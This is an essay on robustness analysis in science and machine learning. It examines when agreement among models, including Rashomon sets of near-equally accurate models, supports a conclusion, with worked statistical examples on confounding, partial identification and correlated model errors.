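Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, dropped the requirement of independence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw a plant's pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. A sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter could also have explained the motion, but powdered minerals moved as well. Early in the twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin reviewed many such experiments and concluded that movements within the liquid itself caused the motion, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

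These experiments were far from independent. Most of them used the same liquid and similar containers and lighting, so if one was misleading, the next probably was too. In Schupbach's view, they were still different in the way that mattered, because each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left standing. He sets five conditions for a new method to add support to a hypothesis H:

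1. Other methods have already detected the result.
2. Both H and a rival explanation, H′, would account for those detections.
3. H and H′ compete. Either they cannot both be true, or accepting H′ leaves H with nothing to explain in those detections.
4. If H is true, the new method is almost certain to detect the result. If H′ is true, it is almost certain not to.
5. The new method detects the result.

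When H and H′ cannot both be true, these conditions guarantee that H becomes more probable. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase:

Pr(H | E and R) = Pr(H | E) × Pr(R | H and E) / Pr(R | E)

Suppose that after seeing various kinds of pollen move, we give a 40% probability to the molecular explanation, 40% to a vital force, and 20% to everything else. For simplicity, assume only one of these can be true. Then we see powdered rock move as well. This was almost certain if the molecular explanation is true, almost impossible if a vital force is responsible, and 50% likely on the remaining explanations. The probability of the molecular explanation rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0 + 0.1), or about 80%. If we had tested another pollen instead, a vital force would have made motion almost certain too, and the probability of the molecular explanation would have risen only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1), or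 about 44%.

The number of methods matters less than which explanations they can rule out, and ruling out a likely explanation helps more than ruling out a far-fetched one. Schupbach applies the same reasoning to models. If someone suspects that the Volterra principle depends on the false assumption that prey cannot hide, biologists can derive the principle from a model in which prey can hide.

### Whether models count like experiments

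Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but doubts that it applies to many models. Molecular motion would directly explain why particles move in each experiment. But if several epidemic models predict that a treatment programme will eradicate a disease, the fact that it would work doesn't explain their agreement on its own, because a poor model could predict anything. The explanation also requires that the models be adequate for the question, and not just by luck.

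According to Harris, this is a problem when the models contradict each other. Eric Winsberg applied Schupbach's account to climate models that estimate how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. If one model gives more than 2 °C, the way it represents clouds might be responsible, so researchers try a different representation. If they still get more than 2 °C, Winsberg would say that this rival explanation has become less likely.

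Harris replies that the choice of cloud representation either matters to the result or doesn't. If it matters, at most one of the two models can be right without luck, so we can't explain their agreement by saying both are adequate. If it doesn't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so running it tested nothing.

Harris compares these possibilities to two rooms of people whom a detective questions about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and anyone else can only guess or lie. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. Once one person in Room B has named a suspect, the detective learns nothing more by asking the others.

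Harris argues that a detective who doesn't know whether the answers come from Room A or Room B can't use Schupbach's account either. This step is doubtful. If the first person in Room A was guessing, the second may well name someone else, whereas the second person in Room B is certain to agree. A matching answer therefore makes it less likely that the first answer was a guess made in Room A. Climate scientists who don't yet know whether the cloud representation matters are in a similar position.

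Room A also suggests a different reason to value agreement. Suppose that exactly one person in the room is a witness and there is no sign of collusion. As more people name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness is one of them, even though most of the others must have guessed. If everyone names the same suspect, the witness must have done so, which corresponds to Orzack and Sober's case of one true model. Harris suggests that agreement among more models could similarly make it more likely that at least one adequate model supports the result. But this depends on how well the collection covers the plausible models. For example, a thousand decision trees do not help much if they all lack the same important input.

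Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that agreement between models and agreement between experiments count in the same way. Both follow from a theorem of probability:

Pr(E₁ and E₂ | H) / Pr(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = (S₁ / S₀) × [Pr(E₁ | H) / Pr(E₁ | not H)] × [Pr(E₂ | H) / Pr(E₂ | not H)]

E₁ and E₂ are two results, from models or instruments, that support H. S is the probability of getting both results divided by the product of their separate probabilities, and it measures how strongly they go together. S₁ is the value of S if H is true, and S₀ is its value if H is false.

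Suppose a model has an 80% chance of showing that risk rises with age if it really does, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. One such result doubles the odds that the rise is real. If a second model has the same chances and errs independently, S₁ and S₀ are both 1, and the two results together multiply the odds by four. But if the second model always gives the same result as the first, S₁ is 1.25 and S₀ is 2.5, so the two results together only double the odds and the second adds no evidence.

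Dethier uses this to answer three objections. One is Nancy Cartwright's 1991 argument that models of the same thing, unlike separate instruments, are often contradictory alternatives. Dethier replies that it matters whether the models' results are correlated, not whether their assumptions are compatible. Newtonian physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both make extremely accurate predictions in a wide range of cases.

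Another objection is that experiments add new observations and models don't. According to Dethier, repeating an experiment supplies more data and reduces random error but doesn't remove any bias in the instrument, while changing the instrument can reveal that bias. Dethier compares changing the model to changing the instrument. Experiments can also share a faulty instrument, just as models can share false assumptions.

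Dethier grants that robustness analysis may often work less well with models than with instruments. Scientists tend to compare many models when they know little about a subject, so each model is weak evidence, and they often can't tell how much evidence another model adds. The comparison with instruments is also limited for near-equal models, because switching from a neural network to a decision tree changes how an analyst processes the data but not the thermometer, questionnaire or hospital record that produced it.

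### Small gains in confidence

Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends a modest claim. Agreement between models can raise confidence in a result without making the result probable. Lehtinen breaks a model down into core assumptions and auxiliary ones (simplifications that may or may not matter), and proposes two rules. Put simply, they are:

- If a modeller derives a result from a new combination of assumptions that includes X, confidence that the result depends on X should rise.
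- If a modeller derives the result without X, confidence that it depends on X should fall, in some cases to zero.

In the original model behind the Volterra principle, prey cannot take cover, the growth of the predator population does not depend on its density, and the poison affects both species in proportion to their numbers. The core of the model is how predators and prey affect each other. Modellers showed that the result does not depend on the assumption about cover by letting prey take cover and getting the same result. Under Lehtinen's rules, this should raise confidence that the result needs the core. It should also raise confidence that the result needs the two remaining simplifications, until someone derives it without them.

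The rules help only if the modeller seriously suspected that the discarded assumption mattered. The possible gain is larger when that suspicion is stronger and the initial confidence in the core is weaker. Lehtinen's objection to Schupbach follows from this. Schupbach requires that the new method be almost certain to give the result if H is true. Lehtinen argues that a modeller could be so sure only if the change already seemed irrelevant, in which case the modeller would learn little from making it.

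McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) object that a derivation can't be evidence, because it only shows that certain assumptions imply a result, which a perfect reasoner would already have known. Lehtinen answers that real modellers often don't know the implications of their assumptions until they work them out.

Lehtinen distinguishes this kind of learning, which concerns what follows from a model's assumptions, from empirical support. But empirical support can be indirect. Suppose a family of climate models reproduces measured temperatures, and its forecasts depend on the same assumptions that let it do so. The measurements then give the forecasts some support, and this support is stronger the more firmly modellers can show that both results depend on those assumptions. Lehtinen concedes that it may never be very strong.

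The rules also make sense for near-equal models. Training is a calculation, so a pattern in a trained model follows from the data, the algorithm and the random choices made during training, much as the Volterra principle follows from a set of assumptions. If a neural network, a decision tree and a logistic regression all show that risk rises with age, the pattern does not depend on anything peculiar to trees. It is then more likely to depend on what the three models share, which is mainly the dataset.

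### Rival explanations of a shared pattern

Schupbach's test can show more exactly what near-equal models add. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to predict which patients will return within a month, and the network gives older patients a higher risk. The hospital wants to know whether ageing itself makes patients more likely to return. At least six other explanations could account for the pattern:

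| Rival explanation | Can more models of the same data rule it out? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed: the pattern comes from random choices in training | Yes, by retraining with other seeds | – |
| Algorithm: the pattern comes from the method of fitting | Yes, if different algorithms also find it | – |
| Model form: the pattern comes from a restriction on the shapes a model can take | Yes, if some of the added models lack the restriction | – |
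| Sampling accident: the pattern holds for these patients by chance | No | Resampling, in part; new patients |
| Measurement error: the records are wrong in a way that creates the pattern | No | Better records or an independent check |
| Confounding: something else affects both age and returns | Only for confounders in the records | Recording the confounder; an experiment where possible |

The random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. Retraining the network with a few other seeds is a good test of whether a finding is due to the seed. If the finding appears each time, the seed is already an unlikely explanation, so a hundredth seed adds very little evidence.

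Changing the algorithm can rule out the possibility that a pattern comes from the algorithm rather than the data, which changing the seed can't do. For example, one method might shrink the influence of correlated inputs while another keeps only one of them. If 100 neural networks have shown a pattern, a decision tree that also shows it is therefore better evidence than another network. But the new algorithm must be able to miss the pattern. If both methods favour the same kinds of input, their agreement does little to rule out the algorithm as the source.

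A model's form can also create a pattern. For example, a straight-line model that shows risk rising with age must show it rising at every age, even if the data contain no difference between patients of 20 and 30. A model that allows curves or steps would show no difference there. Testing whether a restriction created a pattern requires models without that restriction, so adding a thousand straight-line models with different inputs would not help.

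Agreement between models doesn't rule out a sampling accident. If the older patients in this year's records happened to be unusually frail, every accurate model would learn the same accidental pattern. Resampling the patients with the bootstrap helps to estimate how much the pattern could vary by chance, which fitting more kinds of model does not. The bootstrap still assumes that the recorded patients resemble those the hospital wants to know about. Patients from the following year would provide a stronger test.

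Measurement error can be systematic. Suppose the hospital records only returns to its own wards, and younger patients often go to another hospital the second time. The data would show more returns among older patients even if the true rates were equal. All the models learn to predict the recorded outcome, so the more accurate they are, the more closely they reproduce the error. The hospital could check for this error by telephoning a sample of patients and asking whether they had gone elsewhere.

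Confounding is less clear-cut because models can differ in their inputs. In the vaccination example, the confounder was year of birth. If the records include vaccination, an analyst can compare people of different ages with the same vaccination status, and the apparent effect of age may disappear. Adding a model can test for a recorded confounder in this way if the records include enough people of different ages within each vaccination group. If nobody recorded vaccination, adding models cannot separate the two explanations.

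Agreement between models can raise confidence in a finding only up to a limit. Suppose that after seeing a pattern in one network, the hospital assigns probabilities to four explanations: 30% to a real effect of ageing, 30% to an unrecorded confounder, 20% to the model's form, and 20% to the random seed. It then trains many models with different forms and seeds, and all of them show the pattern. If this rules out form and seed, the probabilities of a real effect and of a confounder both rise to 50%. Training another thousand models would change neither probability, because every accurate model would show the pattern under either explanation.

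Agreement about individual predictions can be even less informative, because any two very accurate models are guaranteed in advance to agree about most patients, as in Harris's Room B. Agreement about how risk changes with age can be more informative, because accurate models can sometimes disagree about it.

### When agreement between models matters

These rival explanations matter only if the analyst wants to learn about something beyond the model. Leif Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that researchers disagree about what makes a good explanation partly because they have different aims. If the aim is to find real patterns in the world, robustness matters, because an explanation that changes from one equally accurate model to the next is a poor guide to them. If a bank only needs to say why its own model rejected an application, its explanation isn't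 wrong just because another model would have used different inputs. On this view, whether the Rashomon effect helps or hinders depends on how much the user cares about real patterns. Hancox-Li also warns that unstable explanations can create a moral hazard in some settings. These arguments make robustness a reasonable requirement for someone looking for real patterns, but a confounder or an error in the records can also make a pattern robust.

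In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Timo Freiesleben and colleagues (2024) ask what we can learn about a phenomenon from a model trained to predict it. Each part of a traditional scientific model may stand for something in the world, but the individual weights of a neural network usually don't, so Freiesleben and colleagues propose studying the behaviour of the whole model. For example, when the loss is the squared error, the best possible prediction for people with the same inputs is their average outcome. A model whose predictions are close to these averages can therefore be used to estimate how the average outcome differs between people aged 50 and people aged 70.

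Used this way, the model describes a property of the distribution that the observed data came from. Comparing near-equally accurate models can help show how uncertain the estimate is, since a large difference between them means that good accuracy does not determine the answer. But the average outcome at each age describes the population as it is. To say what would happen to the same people if only their age changed, researchers need causal assumptions that the model's accuracy cannot supply.

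## What mathematics guarantees when every good model agrees

Orzack and Sober accepted that a result shared by every model in a set is true if one of the models is true. For a Rashomon set, the argument has three steps:

1. The Rashomon set contains at least one model that matches the data-generating process in some respect, such as the sign of an effect. (This is the containment assumption.)
2. Every model in the Rashomon set has property P in that respect. For example, they all give the effect a positive sign.
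3. Therefore the process has property P.

When every good model agrees on a finding, the finding is true if at least one of those models is right about it, even if that model is wrong in other respects. The models do not need to be independent. They can be near copies of each other, fitted to the same data by people with the same habits.

However, step 2 has to cover the whole set, because a model nobody found may be the right one. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) gives an example in which the task is to choose the four measurements that best summarise all 19 taken from each of 40 winged aphids. Fourteen published methods all left out the same four measurements. Yet each of the 19 belongs to at least one set of four whose loss is within 1.66 points of the lowest, on a scale of 0 to 100. Anyone who relied on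 the published methods would have wrongly concluded that no good summary uses any of those four measurements.

Step 1 is harder to defend. Fisher and colleagues wrote only that "we may hope that some of these models function in similar ways" to the true process. They studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they fitted their own models to the scores and assumed that at least one good model relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They also noted that different good models may capture different aspects of a process, so an analyst has to defend containment separately for each claim.

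### Two correlated predictors

A small example shows what good models can agree about. Suppose that

Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + noise

The predictors X₁ and X₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. The noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to either predictor. The analyst considers every model of the form b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, uses the average squared error over the whole population as the loss, and sets the tolerance ε at 0.05. The best model has the true coefficients and a loss of 1, all of it due to noise.

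Let d₁ = b₁ − 0.5 and d₂ = b₂ − 0.5 be a model's errors in the two coefficients. Its predictions are then off by an extra d₁X₁ + d₂X₂, and the average square of this amount is its excess loss:

excess loss = d₁² + 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²

The Rashomon set contains every pair of coefficients with an excess loss of at most 0.05. On a graph of b₁ against b₂, these pairs fill an ellipse centred on (0.5, 0.5). Its shape is easier to see in terms of the sum of the two errors, s = d₁ + d₂, and their difference, t = d₁ − d₂:

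excess loss = ½(1 + ρ)s² + ½(1 − ρ)t² = 0.95s² + 0.05t²

An error in the sum adds 19 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the difference, so the ellipse is long and thin. If t is 0, s can be as large as √(0.05/0.95), or 0.23, so the sum of the coefficients lies within 0.23 of 1. If s is 0, t can be as large as 1.

To find the range of b₁ alone, we fix d₁ and set d₂ to −ρd₁, the value that minimizes the excess loss. The excess loss is then (1 − ρ²)d₁², or 0.19d₁², so d₁ can be as large as √(0.05/0.19), or 0.51, in either direction. One extreme is the model −0.01X₁ + 0.96X₂, which hardly uses X₁ and gives it the wrong sign.

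| | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each coefficient | −0.01 to 1.01 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Range of their sum | 0.77 to 1.23 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| Smallest tolerance that lets a coefficient be 0 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

When the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.9, the good models agree that the pair matters, because the sum of the two coefficients is always well above zero, but they disagree about whether X₁ has a positive coefficient. When the correlation is 0, they agree on both points. The true coefficients are the same in both cases, so the disagreement about X₁ is not evidence that its coefficient is zero. The models disagree because, at the higher correlation, X₂ can replace most of the information in X₁.

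With more inputs, the good linear models form an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. An analyst can use this shape to calculate the range of any coefficient, or of any weighted sum of coefficients, without searching the models one by one.

### Hacking intervals

Coker and colleagues use ranges like these to ask whether another honest researcher, making different but reasonable choices, could reach a different conclusion from the same data. Their "hacking interval" runs from the lowest to the highest result that such researchers could report. (By "hacking" they mean working hard on an analysis, not cheating.)

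In one version, the analyst lists the acceptable choices. Coker and colleagues give an example using a method that predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar cases. The best value of k was 5, which gave a prediction of 0.60. Allowing any k from 3 to 7 gave predictions between 0.57 and 0.70.

Coker and colleagues also describe work by Md Noor-E-Alam and Cynthia Rudin on smoking and bone fractures in women, which considered every reasonable way of pairing smokers with similar non-smokers. As long as there were at least 30 pairs in which only one woman had a fracture, the highest possible p-value was 0.003. Coker and colleagues conclude that smoking causes fractures regardless of how a reasonable analyst forms the pairs. The calculation shows that the choice of pairs could not have produced the association. But every pairing used the same recorded characteristics, so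 an unrecorded difference between smokers and non-smokers would have affected them all.

The other version, the "tethered" interval, needs no list of choices. It covers every model in a class whose loss is below a limit θ, which makes it the range of a result over a Rashomon set. For a coefficient in a linear regression, Coker and colleagues derive the interval

β̂ ± √V × √(θ − SSE)

Here β̂ is the least-squares estimate, SSE is the smallest possible sum of squared errors, and V grows as the input becomes more correlated with the other inputs. In the two-predictor example, this gives ±0.51 again.

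The formula also gives the smallest extra error at which the coefficient could be zero, which is β̂²/V. For the correlated predictors this is 0.0475 per case, just below the tolerance of 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.045, every good model would have given X₁ a positive coefficient. Reporting the tolerance at which the models start to disagree is therefore more informative than reporting only whether they agree at one chosen tolerance.

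### A tolerance that is too small

The tethered interval has the same form as an ordinary confidence interval for a regression coefficient. Coker and colleagues prove that the two are identical if the analyst accepts errors up to

θ = SSE × (1 + t²/(n − p − 1))

where n is the number of cases, p is the number of other coefficients, and t is the usual cut-off for the chosen level of confidence, about 2 for 95%. With 80 cases and two predictors, a tolerance of 5% of the SSE gives almost exactly the 95% interval.

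For linear models, "every good model gives this coefficient a positive sign" can mean the same thing as "this coefficient is positive and statistically significant." The gender coefficient in the salary study that Breiman criticised was already significant, so checking every linear model within the matching tolerance would have added nothing.

A small tolerance can break the containment assumption. By the same formula, with 80 cases and a tolerance of 1%, the range corresponds to a confidence level of only about 62%. Even if the true process is exactly linear, in about 38% of samples chance variation makes every model with the true coefficient look more than 1% worse than the best model, so the Rashomon set contains none of them. With 10,000 cases, a tolerance of 0.04% would be enough for 95% confidence.

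### Finite-sample bounds

Fisher and colleagues proved a result that does not require linear models or a known form for the noise. The aim is to cover every model that is good in the population, using only a sample. Some of those models will do badly in the sample by chance, so the analyst has to search with a larger tolerance:

ε′ = ε + 2B × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

B is the largest possible gap between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case, and δ is the chance of error the analyst will accept. The analyst finds the lowest and highest values of some property, such as the predicted risk for one patient, among all models whose loss on the sample is within ε′ of the reference model's. With probability at least 1 − δ, this range includes the value for every model whose loss in the population is within ε of the reference model's. The proof needs no separate limit on how flexible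 the class is, because it only has to show that two of these population models, the ones with the lowest and highest values, are also in the sample set.

This guarantee requires a much larger tolerance. If the loss is the error rate, B is 1. To cover all models within one percentage point of the reference with 95% confidence, an analyst with 1,000 cases has to search every model within 9.6 points. The required tolerance falls to 3.7 points with 10,000 cases and 1.9 points with 100,000. The theory also assumes that the analyst did not use the same data to choose the reference model.

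The bounds for model class reliance are wider still, because a model's reliance on a variable is itself an estimate. Fisher and colleagues enlarge the tolerance in a similar way, find the lowest and highest reliance in the sample, then widen that range by a margin for the error in measuring reliance. Suppose no classifier in the set can have a sample error below 10%, and the analyst takes the most cautious value for the loss after scrambling. With 1,000 cases, the margin for a 95% bound is 3.75. Even if every good model had a reliance of 3 in the sample, the lower bound would fall below 1 and so would not show that they all use the variable. With 100,000 cases, the margin is still about 0.5.

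A second theorem gives inner bounds, which show that the true range has at least a certain width. To derive them, Fisher and colleagues shrink the tolerance so that no model enters the set by luck, and they need a limit on the complexity of the class. Proving that good models disagree requires the inner bounds, while the outer bounds are enough to prove that they all agree. Fisher and colleagues admit that their intervals are "impractically large". They use the theorems to justify the simple estimate from the sample, and they use the bootstrap to judge sampling error.

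All these bounds describe the good models in a class. Unlimited data would remove the margins, but the analyst would still need the containment assumption to conclude anything about the process that generated the data.

### Reporting only what all good models share

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) base a method for explaining predictions on the motto "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". They start from feature attributions, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. They report that an input raised a prediction, or that one input mattered more than another, only if every good model agrees. This produces a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of inputs unranked.

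Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data in which inputs 1 and 2 played identical roles and input 4 had no effect. Four networks ranked input 2 above input 1. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, reversed that order. Two existing methods, one that averages the attributions and one that averages the ranks, both put input 2 first. Their own method left inputs 1 and 2 unordered, placed both above input 3, and dropped input 4 because the sign of its attribution differed between networks.

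Requiring every good model to agree means that one model can block a statement that 999 others support. Laberge and colleagues defend this requirement because the model that disagrees is also a good model, so its existence is enough to cast doubt on the statement. This fits the containment argument, which assumes that the set contains a matching model, not that each model is equally likely to be the matching one.

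Requiring unanimity also has a technical advantage over requiring a majority, because it can never order inputs in a circle. Suppose three models rank inputs A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so a two-thirds majority produces a circle instead of a ranking.

Laberge and colleagues' way of choosing the tolerance is harder to justify. They plot how many statements survive at each tolerance and pick a value large enough to reveal disagreement but small enough to leave some statements to report. In a study of house prices, they chose a value at which a slightly larger tolerance would not have removed many more statements. But the number of surviving statements doesn't indicate whether the set contains a model that matches the process. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear rule for choosing the tolerance, and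 suggest that Fisher and colleagues' finite-sample result could supply one.

### A class that is too narrow

Leaving out an input can replace disagreement among good models with agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose the true coefficients in the two-predictor example are −0.2 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, with the correlation still at 0.9. If the analyst allows both predictors, the coefficient of X₁ ranges from −0.71 to 0.31 across the good models, so they disagree about its sign, and the range includes the true value. If the analyst drops X₂, the best coefficient for X₁ becomes −0.2 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.7, because X₁ now also picks up part of the effect of X₂. The coefficient then ranges from 0.48 to 0.92, so every good model gives X₁ a positive coefficient even though the true one is negative.

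Laberge and colleagues did something similar with the house prices. They kept only one of any two inputs with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they suspected that correlated inputs would make the good models disagree more. That makes the explanations clearer, but the remaining agreement holds only among models that cannot use the discarded inputs.

Their study of census data uses another kind of narrow class. They trained 1,000 decision trees to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then examined every random forest built from at least 798 of those trees. For one woman with a high income and a low prediction, no forest gave gender much importance. They suggested that a company could use such a result in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. But any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so their results could hardly differ much. The collection is also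 only part of the Rashomon set, since forests with fewer trees can be within the tolerance. And a forest that does not use gender may still use inputs that carry information about it, such as marital status.

Analysts can also produce agreement by editing the models. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin take the pairs of models that disagree most, check which model in each pair does worse on held-out cases in the region where they differ, and correct its predictions there. This often brings disagreement close to zero. They note that these corrections do not directly fix a bias that all the models share, because such a bias causes no disagreement, so they add a step that compares each model's predictions with the recorded outcomes of similar cases. This step can correct a shared bias only if the recorded outcomes are right.

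In another step, they find cases whose recorded outcome differs widely from the good models' average prediction, and reverse the outcome if the case is in the training data. This treats agreement among the models as evidence that the record is wrong. The record may often be wrong, but this step would also erase genuine exceptions, which are the evidence that could show that the models are wrong.

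### An unrecorded cause

Now return to the original example, in which both coefficients were 0.5, but suppose that neither predictor has any effect on the outcome. Instead, an unrecorded variable U, with mean 0 and variance 1, affects all three:

X₁ = 0.949U + noise

X₂ = 0.949U + noise

Y = 1.001U + noise

The three noise terms are independent, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.947. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is again 0.9, and each has the same relationship with Y as before. If all the variables follow normal distributions, the recorded data have the same distribution as in the first example, apart from rounding. The Rashomon set is therefore the same ellipse, and the coefficients in every good model sum to between 0.77 and 1.23. Yet raising X₁ and X₂ by one unit each would not change Y.

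The class is wide enough in this case to include the model with both coefficients at zero, which is correct about the effects. But that model has a loss of 1.95, against 1 for the best, because it ignores X₁ and X₂, which are both good predictors of U. It would enter the Rashomon set only if the tolerance were at least 0.95, 19 times the value the analyst chose. More data or neural networks would not help, because 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ is still the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs.

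Whether the set contains a correct model depends on the claim. The set contains one for the claim that people with higher values of X₁ and X₂ tend to have higher values of Y, so the unanimous conclusion is true. But every model in the set is wrong about what would happen if someone changed X₁ and X₂. Coker and colleagues assume no unmeasured confounding when they interpret their regression intervals as ranges for a treatment effect.

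### Partial identification

Economists call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it only to a range. Charles Manski worked out such ranges for treatment effects in 1990. Suppose half of a group of patients chose to take a drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of those who did not take it. Nobody knows how many of the patients who took the drug would have recovered without it, or how many of the others would have recovered with it.

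Suppose half of the patients in a study took a drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. Every accurate model would agree that recovery was 20 percentage points more common among those who took the drug. If everyone had taken it, the overall recovery rate would have been between 30% and 80%, because the half who did take it contribute 30 points and the other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 20% and 70%. The drug's average effect is therefore somewhere between −40 and +60 points, and adding a million more patients would not narrow that range.

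Parikh describes partial identification as a special case of the Rashomon effect, in which the tolerance is zero and the set of equally good models never shrinks. This is true if the models are causal, meaning that they state what would happen under each treatment. D'Amour calls the comparison between prediction models and causal models an "inexact analogy".

With squared error, unlimited data and a flexible class, only one prediction rule is best wherever there are data. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the prediction models come to agree completely there, while the causal models that fit the data still contradict each other. In the confounding example, raising both predictors by one unit increases Y by 1 under one causal model and has no effect under another. An analyst who looks only at a Rashomon set of prediction models will not see this disagreement. Averaging the two causal models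 gives an effect of 0.5, which matches neither model.

Only different data or further assumptions can narrow the range. An experiment that changed X₁ and X₂ would settle the matter directly. Sometimes knowledge of the subject is enough. In the 1950s, some scientists suspected that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strongly such a gene would have to be related to smoking to explain the whole association, and the answer was biologically implausible. (Researchers have since developed bounds on variable importance that allow for a confounder of limited strength.)

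### Small changes to the data

Unanimity would be a poor test if changing a few records could overturn it. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the Rashomon set changes gradually as the data change. Suppose two datasets of n cases differ in at most K of them. Any model whose error rate is within ε of the best on one dataset is then within ε + 2K/n of the best on the other, because changing K cases can raise a model's error rate by at most K/n and lower the best error rate by at most K/n.

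An analyst can use this to check whether unanimity would survive small changes in the data. Suppose that with 1,000 cases, every model within five percentage points of the best gives age a positive effect. Then after any change to 20 of the cases, every model within one point of the new best would still give age a positive effect. Checking only the models within one point of the original best would not guarantee this. In tests on four datasets, Hsu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the models remained in the set after they changed 6% of the cases. This suggests that the set is fairly stable, but a single new model that disagrees is enough to break unanimity.

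A second theorem covers slight changes in a population's mix of inputs when the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new populations is at most ε²/8, models within ε/2 of the best before the change are within ε of the best afterwards. This limit allows only very small changes. With a tolerance ε of two percentage points, a rise in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% would reach it.

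Neither theorem applies to a new sample, in which all the cases may be different, or to a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. In the vaccination example, the age at which risk rises shifts over time, so the second theorem does not apply.

Stability also limits what an analyst can learn by repeating the test. If the good models agree by a comfortable margin, they are certain to agree again after a few records change, so the second agreement is not evidence against a confounder.

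## Whether models trained on the same data err independently

The containment argument works even if the models are nearly identical, provided that one of them is right. Another common argument, which Wimsatt made for methods in general, treats models as separate reports. For this argument, nobody has to know in advance that any one model is right, but the models have to err at least partly independently.

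Suppose a model shows a finding with probability 0.8 if the finding is real and 0.2 if it isn't. One such result multiplies the odds that the finding is real by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Five independent results multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises the probability from 50% to 99.9%. But if the other four models are copies of the first, they add no evidence, as in Dethier's example, and the probability rises only to 80%.

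### The effective number of reports

Models trained on the same data usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey sampling, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, converts a group of correlated reports into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance as the average of the models' actual errors. Suppose there are N models, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N, while the average of the correlated errors has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number is therefore N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

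| Correlation between errors | 10 models count as | 1,000 models count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of 1,000 models have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the models count as about two independent ones. The effective number stays below 1/ρ however many models an analyst adds, so reducing the correlation soon matters more than training more models.

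### When two training runs disagree

The simplest way to get another model is to train the same network again with a different random seed. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, did this with image classifiers and compared how often a network was wrong on the test images with how often two runs gave different answers. If both runs have an error rate of e, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the images to a fraction 2e of them. The two rates were close. For networks trained on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, changing only the starting weights gave an average test error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%.

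Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the collection of possible runs is calibrated. For a hospital predicting which patients will return, calibration means that among patients for whom 90% of runs predict a return, 90% do return, and the same holds for every other percentage.

The proof is short when there are only two outcomes. Among patients for whom 90% of runs predict a return, two runs picked at random disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Calibration means that 90% of these patients returned. A random run is wrong with probability 10% about those who returned and 90% about those who did not, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, also 18%. If a share q of the runs predicts a return, both rates are 2q(1 − q). Since they are equal for every q, they are also equal over all patients.

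The hospital could therefore estimate its network's error rate for new patients before knowing their outcomes, by training the network twice and counting how often the two versions disagree. The estimate would not show which predictions are wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that disagreement is higher than error for many individual images and lower for many others, but the differences roughly cancel out.

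The theorem gives no independent reason to trust unanimous predictions, because calibration already implies that they are right. If every run predicts that certain patients will return, calibration requires that all of those patients return.

It also implies that the runs' errors are far from independent. With a yes-or-no outcome, two runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each is wrong for 10% of patients and they disagree for 10%, then each must be wrong alone for 5% and both wrong for the same 5%. Independent errors would coincide for only 1% of patients. The correlation between the runs' errors is 0.44, so by Kish's formula any number of runs would count as at most 2.25 independent ones.

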